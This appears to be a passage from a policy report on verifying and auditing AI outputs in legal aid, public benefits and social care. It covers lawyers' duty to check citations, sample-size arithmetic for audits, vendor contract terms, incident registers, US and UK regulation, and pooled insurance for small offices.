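The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says lawyers must reasonably understand what an AI tool can and can't do, and must verify its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Williams notes that the opinion allows less verification if earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

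Courts are less flexible about citations. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit said that lawyers must carefully examine every citation they submit, and that Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to a staff member. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice said that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before relying on it in court or advising a client. These sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and reputable publishers' databases. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

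Confirming that cited cases exist may not be enough. Berman (2026) reports in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* that an Oregon appeals court expects lawyers to do more.

### Does a duty to verify protect clients or only allocate blame?

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that the duty does protect people. Lawyers check AI drafts, it argues, because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation would be worse for them than the work of checking. Berman quotes a federal appeals court as saying that checking citations is "easier now than ever", since lawyers can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis.

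Williams, who works for New York's courts, is more sceptical. He argues that legal institutions demand careful review because they lack evidence about how often AI tools fail at particular tasks. The burden, he says, falls on those least able to carry it, including legal aid programmes told to establish their own error rates. He also describes a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output.

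Vendors have an interest on both sides of this argument. Thomson Reuters' *From Trust but Verify to Do Not Trust Until Verified* calls it "unrealistic at scale" to expect people to verify every AI-generated assertion by hand, and recommends tools that find likely errors. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) quotes a chief executive who markets a citation report as "documented proof" that partners met their ethical obligations. Such a report may lead someone to catch an error, but it is marketed as a way to protect the lawyer.

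Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found that the number was still growing. There might have been many more without sanctions, so the count doesn't show whether sanctions deter them. Stanford CIS found that its sample of 114 cases overwhelmingly involved solo lawyers or small firms. These lawyers may lack colleagues to check their work, or they may file a large share of ordinary cases.

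A simple model suggests that the threat of sanctions works for some errors and not others. A lawyer has a financial reason to check if

cost of checking < reduction in the chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $60 an hour and the penalty is $2,000. Looking up 20 citations costs her $40. If this lowers her chance of a penalty by five percentage points, it saves her $100 on average, so it is worth doing. Reading all 20 cases costs another $160. If judges rarely notice misdescribed cases, and reading lowers her chance of a penalty by only one more point, it saves her just $20. If she leaves an argument out of 20 minutes of unrecorded advice, the chance of a penalty is close to zero. Many lawyers will check anyway because they care about their clients, but the threat of sanctions adds little incentive.

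So the duty is a safeguard against invented cases in court, where checking is easy and an opponent may also check. For omissions and unrecorded advice, it mostly determines whom to blame afterwards. That can help a client prove negligence, but it doesn't give the lawyer more time. A California defender with less than an hour per case can't spend 3 hours 20 minutes checking citations, so she has to use AI for less of the work or accept the risk of errors.

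The High Court of Justice placed some of the responsibility on managing partners and heads of chambers. It said that they must take practical measures to ensure that lawyers comply, and that courts can ask in future hearings on AI misuse whether they took those measures.

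## What should employers and funders settle before and after deployment?

A worker can look up a citation, but only her employer can set her caseload, negotiate with a vendor or search her colleagues' files for the same mistake. The employer usually does these things with a funder's money, and as of late 2026, most of the official advice on how to do them is voluntary.

### Testing with the office's own staff and cases

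A vendor's accuracy figure describes the tool alone, but clients are affected by how workers use its answers. An office can measure this before buying the tool by having staff work through closed cases with known answers, half with the tool and half without. A senior colleague can then mark the results without knowing which cases involved the tool. The Colorado unemployment trial worked much like this.

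The office should also plant some errors, because a good tool may make too few mistakes to show whether staff notice them. If it plants 20 and staff catch 12, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, a range too wide to distinguish a mediocre office from a very good one. A test this size would probably still expose an office whose staff catch only a fifth of errors, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did.

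*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a British charity, held with vendors and councils. Several contributors discouraged long, loosely defined pilots and preferred short tests with an agreed measure of success. Vendors benefit from short pilots because they lead to a sale sooner, but the advice seems sound if the measure is right. Contributors also wanted councils to monitor summaries as well as transcripts for errors, including critical omissions.

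Amanda Renteria of Code for America told Axios that states should try a benefits tool in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. This would catch a failure like MiDAS, but it would probably miss a tool that wrongly cut off 10 households in a county with 2,000 cases, so the state would also need to recheck individual decisions.

### Paying for time to check

The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the time social workers needed to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. If a council reserved half an hour of that saving for checking, the social worker would still gain two hours. But if the council has cut its budget to match the full 2.5 hours saved, she has no time left to check. Contributors to Lacey's report worried that pressure to save money would push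 councils into using AI before they had thought through the legal and ethical problems.

The department gives no error rate for Swindon. It also counts the cut in the assessment conversation itself, from 90 minutes to 30, as a success. Some of the lost hour was probably note-taking, but an older man might need that hour before he admits that he has been falling.

Public defence already has a rule that could protect time to check drafts. Under a 2006 American Bar Association ethics opinion, supervisors should monitor defenders' workloads and reassign or refuse cases when lawyers can't represent everyone competently. The Californian caseloads show how often offices fail to do this. Funders can make it harder by paying only for closed cases, because an office that checks its drafts will look less productive than one that doesn't.

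### Contract terms

In August 2026, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026), in *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, told Scottish health boards and councils to consider fully who would be liable under their contracts with AI suppliers. Four terms matter most to clients:

| Term | What it allows | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error logs the office can search | Finding out what the tool told a client, and who else got the same answer | More private data to protect |
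| Notice before the model changes | Repeating the test on the new version | Staff need time to repeat it |
| Indemnity for wrong output | Recovering compensation the office has paid | Worth little if the vendor is insolvent or caps the amount |
| Proof of insurance | A source of money for large claims | The policy may exclude AI |

The indemnities that large AI companies advertise mostly cover copyright claims, and that cover does not help a charity that gave a tenant the wrong deadline. In England, solicitors who do certain court work for law centres must make sure that the centre has adequate insurance. An American charity's policy may exclude generative AI, and standard wording for such exclusions in general liability policies became available in January 2026. Before staff start using the tool, an office should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers the tool's errors.

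A law centre with ten subscriptions has little power to change a vendor's terms, but it can borrow wording for its contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, publishes a free vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to complete, and the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses for public buyers. Buying as a group would probably help more, because a vendor has more reason to negotiate with fifty law centres than with one.

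### Deciding not to deploy

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, told Axios that states must either vet these technologies properly or run their programmes in a lower-tech way. An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *States continue to explore solutions to federal rule changes* (2026) doubted that AI would help much in deciding eligibility, because members of one family can qualify for different programmes. Models have improved since she spoke in January, but in October they still did poorly on benefits questions that combined several rules.

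Lacey's contributors thought that withholding AI from workers could drive them to use it without supervision. An employer that decides against a tool therefore has to tell staff why and give them another way to get through the work.

A partial refusal, which lets software approve requests but not deny them, may be better. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, reports that some states and health plans let software approve Medicaid treatments in advance without human review. Interviewees emphasised that their tools do not deny requests. A wrong approval gets the patient a treatment she may not need, which is usually less serious than a wrong refusal. SNAP is different because households have to repay benefits that were wrongly approved. Staff may also become suspicious of requests the software didn't approve.

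### Auditing a small office

Once a tool is in use, the office should regularly pick finished outputs at random, after staff have corrected them, and check them fully. If a share *p* of outputs contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of finding no serious error in *n* outputs falls to 5% when the true error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is the rule of three, applied earlier to patients in Nairobi. If 100 outputs contain no serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 outputs with no serious error.

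| Outputs checked | Serious errors found | True rate could be as high as | Time at 20 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 6% | 17 hours |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 33 hours |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100 hours |

A clean sample of 100 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a 3% error rate would affect 60 clients in an office with 2,000 cases a year and one output per case. A clean sample is more reassuring in a very small office because it covers more of the work. If an office produces 200 outputs a year and finds nothing wrong in a random 100, the full 200 probably contain no more than four serious errors, or 2%.

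These limits assume that the auditor notices every error. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes roughly

3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

Going by the Los Angeles results on easy questions, an auditor who reads the AI's answer first might catch only 30% of its errors. If she found no errors in 100 outputs, she could rule out only an error rate above 10%. If she worked out her own answer first and caught 75% of errors, the same result would rule out a rate above about 4%.

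Checking two outputs a week takes 40 minutes and covers about 100 in a year. But the count has to restart whenever the vendor changes the model or the government changes an important rule, which means many offices would never reach 300. A random sample can also miss rare cases. If 2% of clients are immigrants subject to unusual eligibility rules, a sample of 100 will include about two of them. The office should therefore also choose some outputs deliberately, starting with those in which a client was told she didn't qualify or was too late.

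### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Counting complaints can miss errors, though it is much cheaper than auditing. Before a client complains, she has to discover the mistake, connect it to the office and decide that complaining is worth the risk. A claimant may need the same caseworker to help with next month's renewal. A mother may fear that her social worker will think she is being difficult and record it. Lacey's contributors had a similar concern about consent, which may not mean much when someone relies on the service asking for it.

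Localio and colleagues measured a similar gap in 1991 from New York hospital records. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight of whom had filed malpractice claims. Complaining is much easier than suing, so the share who complain is presumably higher. But an injured patient usually knows she is hurt, while a woman wrongly told that she can't get SNAP may believe it.

Suppose an office's AI errors harm 40 clients a year and each has a 5% chance of complaining. The office would get two complaints a year on average, and none in about one year in eight. It could learn more by calling a random sample of clients, as long as the caller is not their caseworker.

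### Four duties to clients after deployment

| Step | Examples of who must do it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people AI was used | Health insurers in Alabama; users of high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027 | No good test of whether it helps clients catch errors |
| Name someone who can correct errors | UK organisations must offer human intervention in fully automated decisions | No direct test |
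| Report incidents to a register | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU, for serious incidents, from December 2027 | Useful in aviation and medicine, but many cases go unreported |
| Trace everyone affected | US states must restore SNAP benefits they discover they wrongly withheld | Worked in past scandals, often years late |

These steps are largely voluntary for most charities, but lawyers have stricter duties to tell clients about AI use. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says that a lawyer must disclose AI use if the client asks, and should consult the client if AI output will influence a significant decision in the case.

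A notice is useful only if it gives the client something to do. "We may use AI" on a website would not have helped the Los Angeles tenant. Her advice letter could have included a note such as "We used AI to work out your deadline. If your court papers show a different date, call this number today." That could have helped because she would have needed only to compare two dates, not to understand the tool.

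Whoever answers that number needs the authority to change a record or reopen the advice. Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) tells staff who are in any doubt to ask their line manager. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) uses the same sentence, probably because both come from a shared template. A line manager is a sensible first contact for staff but may know no more about the tool than they do. Clients need a contact too.

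Shared registers could warn one office about an error that another has already found. The best-known public register of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, is voluntary and slow. Its editors created *Incident 1572* (2026), on the false quotations in *Farris*, in July 2026, three months after the court's ruling and more than eight months after Howe filed the brief. The entry relies on a single report, but it names the product, which helps an office deciding whether to buy it. In English social care, Lacey found that councils' routes for sharing problems were inconsistent and sometimes depended on chance connections. The Institute now runs quarterly sessions where councils can raise problems for the government's attention, and 54 people attended the first.

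Even established registers miss many incidents. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often side effects from medicines are reported and found that a median of 94% went unreported. American aviation gets more reports partly by protecting the people who make them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI register for overstretched workers would probably need similar protection, with exceptions for deliberate misconduct.

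Tracing everyone affected by an error depends on the logs. Suppose a tool gave an outdated eviction deadline for six months, during which the office handled 1,000 cases. Without logs, staff would have to check every file, which would take 83 hours at five minutes each. If the log shows which 40 cases involved the deadline, reviewing each one and telephoning the client would take 10 hours at 15 minutes per case.

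Agencies need to find errors quickly because people's rights expire. Under federal rules, a state that discovers it has wrongly withheld SNAP benefits must restore them without waiting for the household to ask, but generally for no more than 12 months back. If an agency finds a fault after two years, some households will have permanently lost a year of benefits. After a Massachusetts chemist was caught falsifying drug tests in 2012, courts took until 2017 to dismiss more than 21,000 cases. The dismissals were possible partly because laboratory records linked her to particular samples. An office with no AI logs would be unable to identify the affected cases.

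### American rules in late 2026

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) gives the most detailed federal instructions on AI in SNAP. A state must get the agency's approval before using AI. Its request must explain how the tool will affect people's access to benefits, how the state will monitor accuracy over time, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals. The last requirement could help claimants a great deal, because a hearing officer could see whether a false flag started the case. But the memo is guidance, and carries a notice that guidance normally lacks the force of law. Its list of what a request must cover also does not include telling claimants about the AI.

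USDA published a broader framework in 2024 under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025, the White House told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but the instruction doesn't cover the states that run SNAP.

SNAP law also requires civil servants hired under a merit system to decide who is eligible. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026) invited states to propose trials using other staff while the agency reviews how that requirement fits with new federal staffing advice. The memo doesn't mention AI, but a contractor paid per case would have less reason than a salaried civil servant to stop and question a tool's suggestion.

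Some states have weakened their general AI laws. Colorado dropped its requirements for deployers to manage risks and assess a tool's impact, and deployers can now generally post a prominent website notice instead of telling people individually, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). New York's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* originally included impact assessments for state agencies. The state has since repealed the law's accountability requirements but kept its protections for public employees' jobs, according to *New York's LOADinG Act* from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Those protections may help clients indirectly by keeping experienced staff, but they don't show whether a tool works.

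Health insurance law has moved the other way. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven new laws. Since October, Alabama's law has barred insurers from letting AI alone decide whether to cover treatment and has required them to disclose its use in reviews. Such laws generally apply to private plans that run Medicaid for a state, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and the largest group takes effect in January 2027. These laws cover treatment decisions, so they would not help someone whom an eligibility worker wrongly removed from Medicaid. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, addresses eligibility decisions in a voluntary guide, *AI for Medicaid Adjudication* (2026). More than 40 health organisations contributed to the project.

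### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals and the British response

After studying social workers' AI transcription tools, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the government to make councils publish their use of these tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is already mandatory for central government departments. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the Institute also wanted more varied pilots, a research centre to collect evidence on AI in public services, and guidance on using the tools in formal proceedings. An advisory board of people who have used care services would help shape that guidance. CASCAIDr adds that the Institute wanted AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable and accountability to extend beyond the individual worker.

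Marking AI-generated text in the records seems especially worthwhile. It would cost little, and a judge or a new social worker would know which sentences to question. With marked records, the Victorian department could also have found possible ChatGPT use far more easily than by looking for American spellings.

The government does not appear to have published a formal reply. The non-statutory guidance that the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care issued in November covers some of the same ground. At its launch, England's chief social worker for children said that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI, but the ministers' announcement promoted time savings without mentioning the Institute's findings. The health department's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) is a separate best-practice guide for care providers.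 Scotland's interim guidance, issued ahead of a full framework, encourages every organisation to have an AI oversight group and to involve trade unions early.

### Can the poorest organisations afford this?

Duties like these cost a small organisation more per client. A charity with three staff has to read the same contract and assess the same tool as a council with 3,000. In *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026), a charity says that social care providers need more support to adopt AI safely. Councils struggle too. In *From engagement to delivery* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), from the English local government ministry, 60 councils said in April 2026 that they had no clear minimum standard to follow, found the existing guidance confusing and lacked the skills to buy and govern AI tools. If the law required a full assessment from every charity,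 some would stop using AI, and others would fill in the form without doing the work.

Much of the work needs doing only once, however, so organisations can share the cost. If a thorough test costs $60,000, hardly any law centre could pay for it alone, but 100 of them could pay $600 each. The ministry is paying the Local Government Association to develop a standard assessment template that councils can use for any AI tool. In the United States, a philanthropically funded team built and tested the public benefits chatbot that Chen and colleagues evaluated. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), explored uses of AI in SNAP on behalf of many agencies.

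A shared test can find an outdated federal rule, but it can't show whether one office's staff check properly or whether the tool gets the local court's procedures right, so each office would still need its own planted errors and small audit. Offices can also pool their audits. If ten offices each spend only 10 hours checking 30 outputs and find no errors, together they have checked 300. But the 1% limit then applies to their average, and one careless office could be much worse.

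Insurance could spread the cost of the errors that remain. The National Legal Aid & Defender Association already offers malpractice cover designed for legal aid and defender offices. Suppose each of 200 offices has a 1% chance a year of causing a $500,000 loss. Such a loss could close an office that had to pay alone, but in a pool each would pay about $5,000 a year plus running costs. The pool could also require members to keep logs, and because it would receive claims from many offices, its managers might spot a faulty tool before any single member did.

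Insurance pools depend on members having their losses at different times, but an AI error can affect many offices at once. If most of the 200 offices use the same tool and it gets one deadline wrong, 50 of them might claim a total of $25 million in the same year, against $1 million in premiums. The pool would need a larger insurer or a government to back it, or it would have to cap what it pays, leaving clients to bear the rest of the loss.
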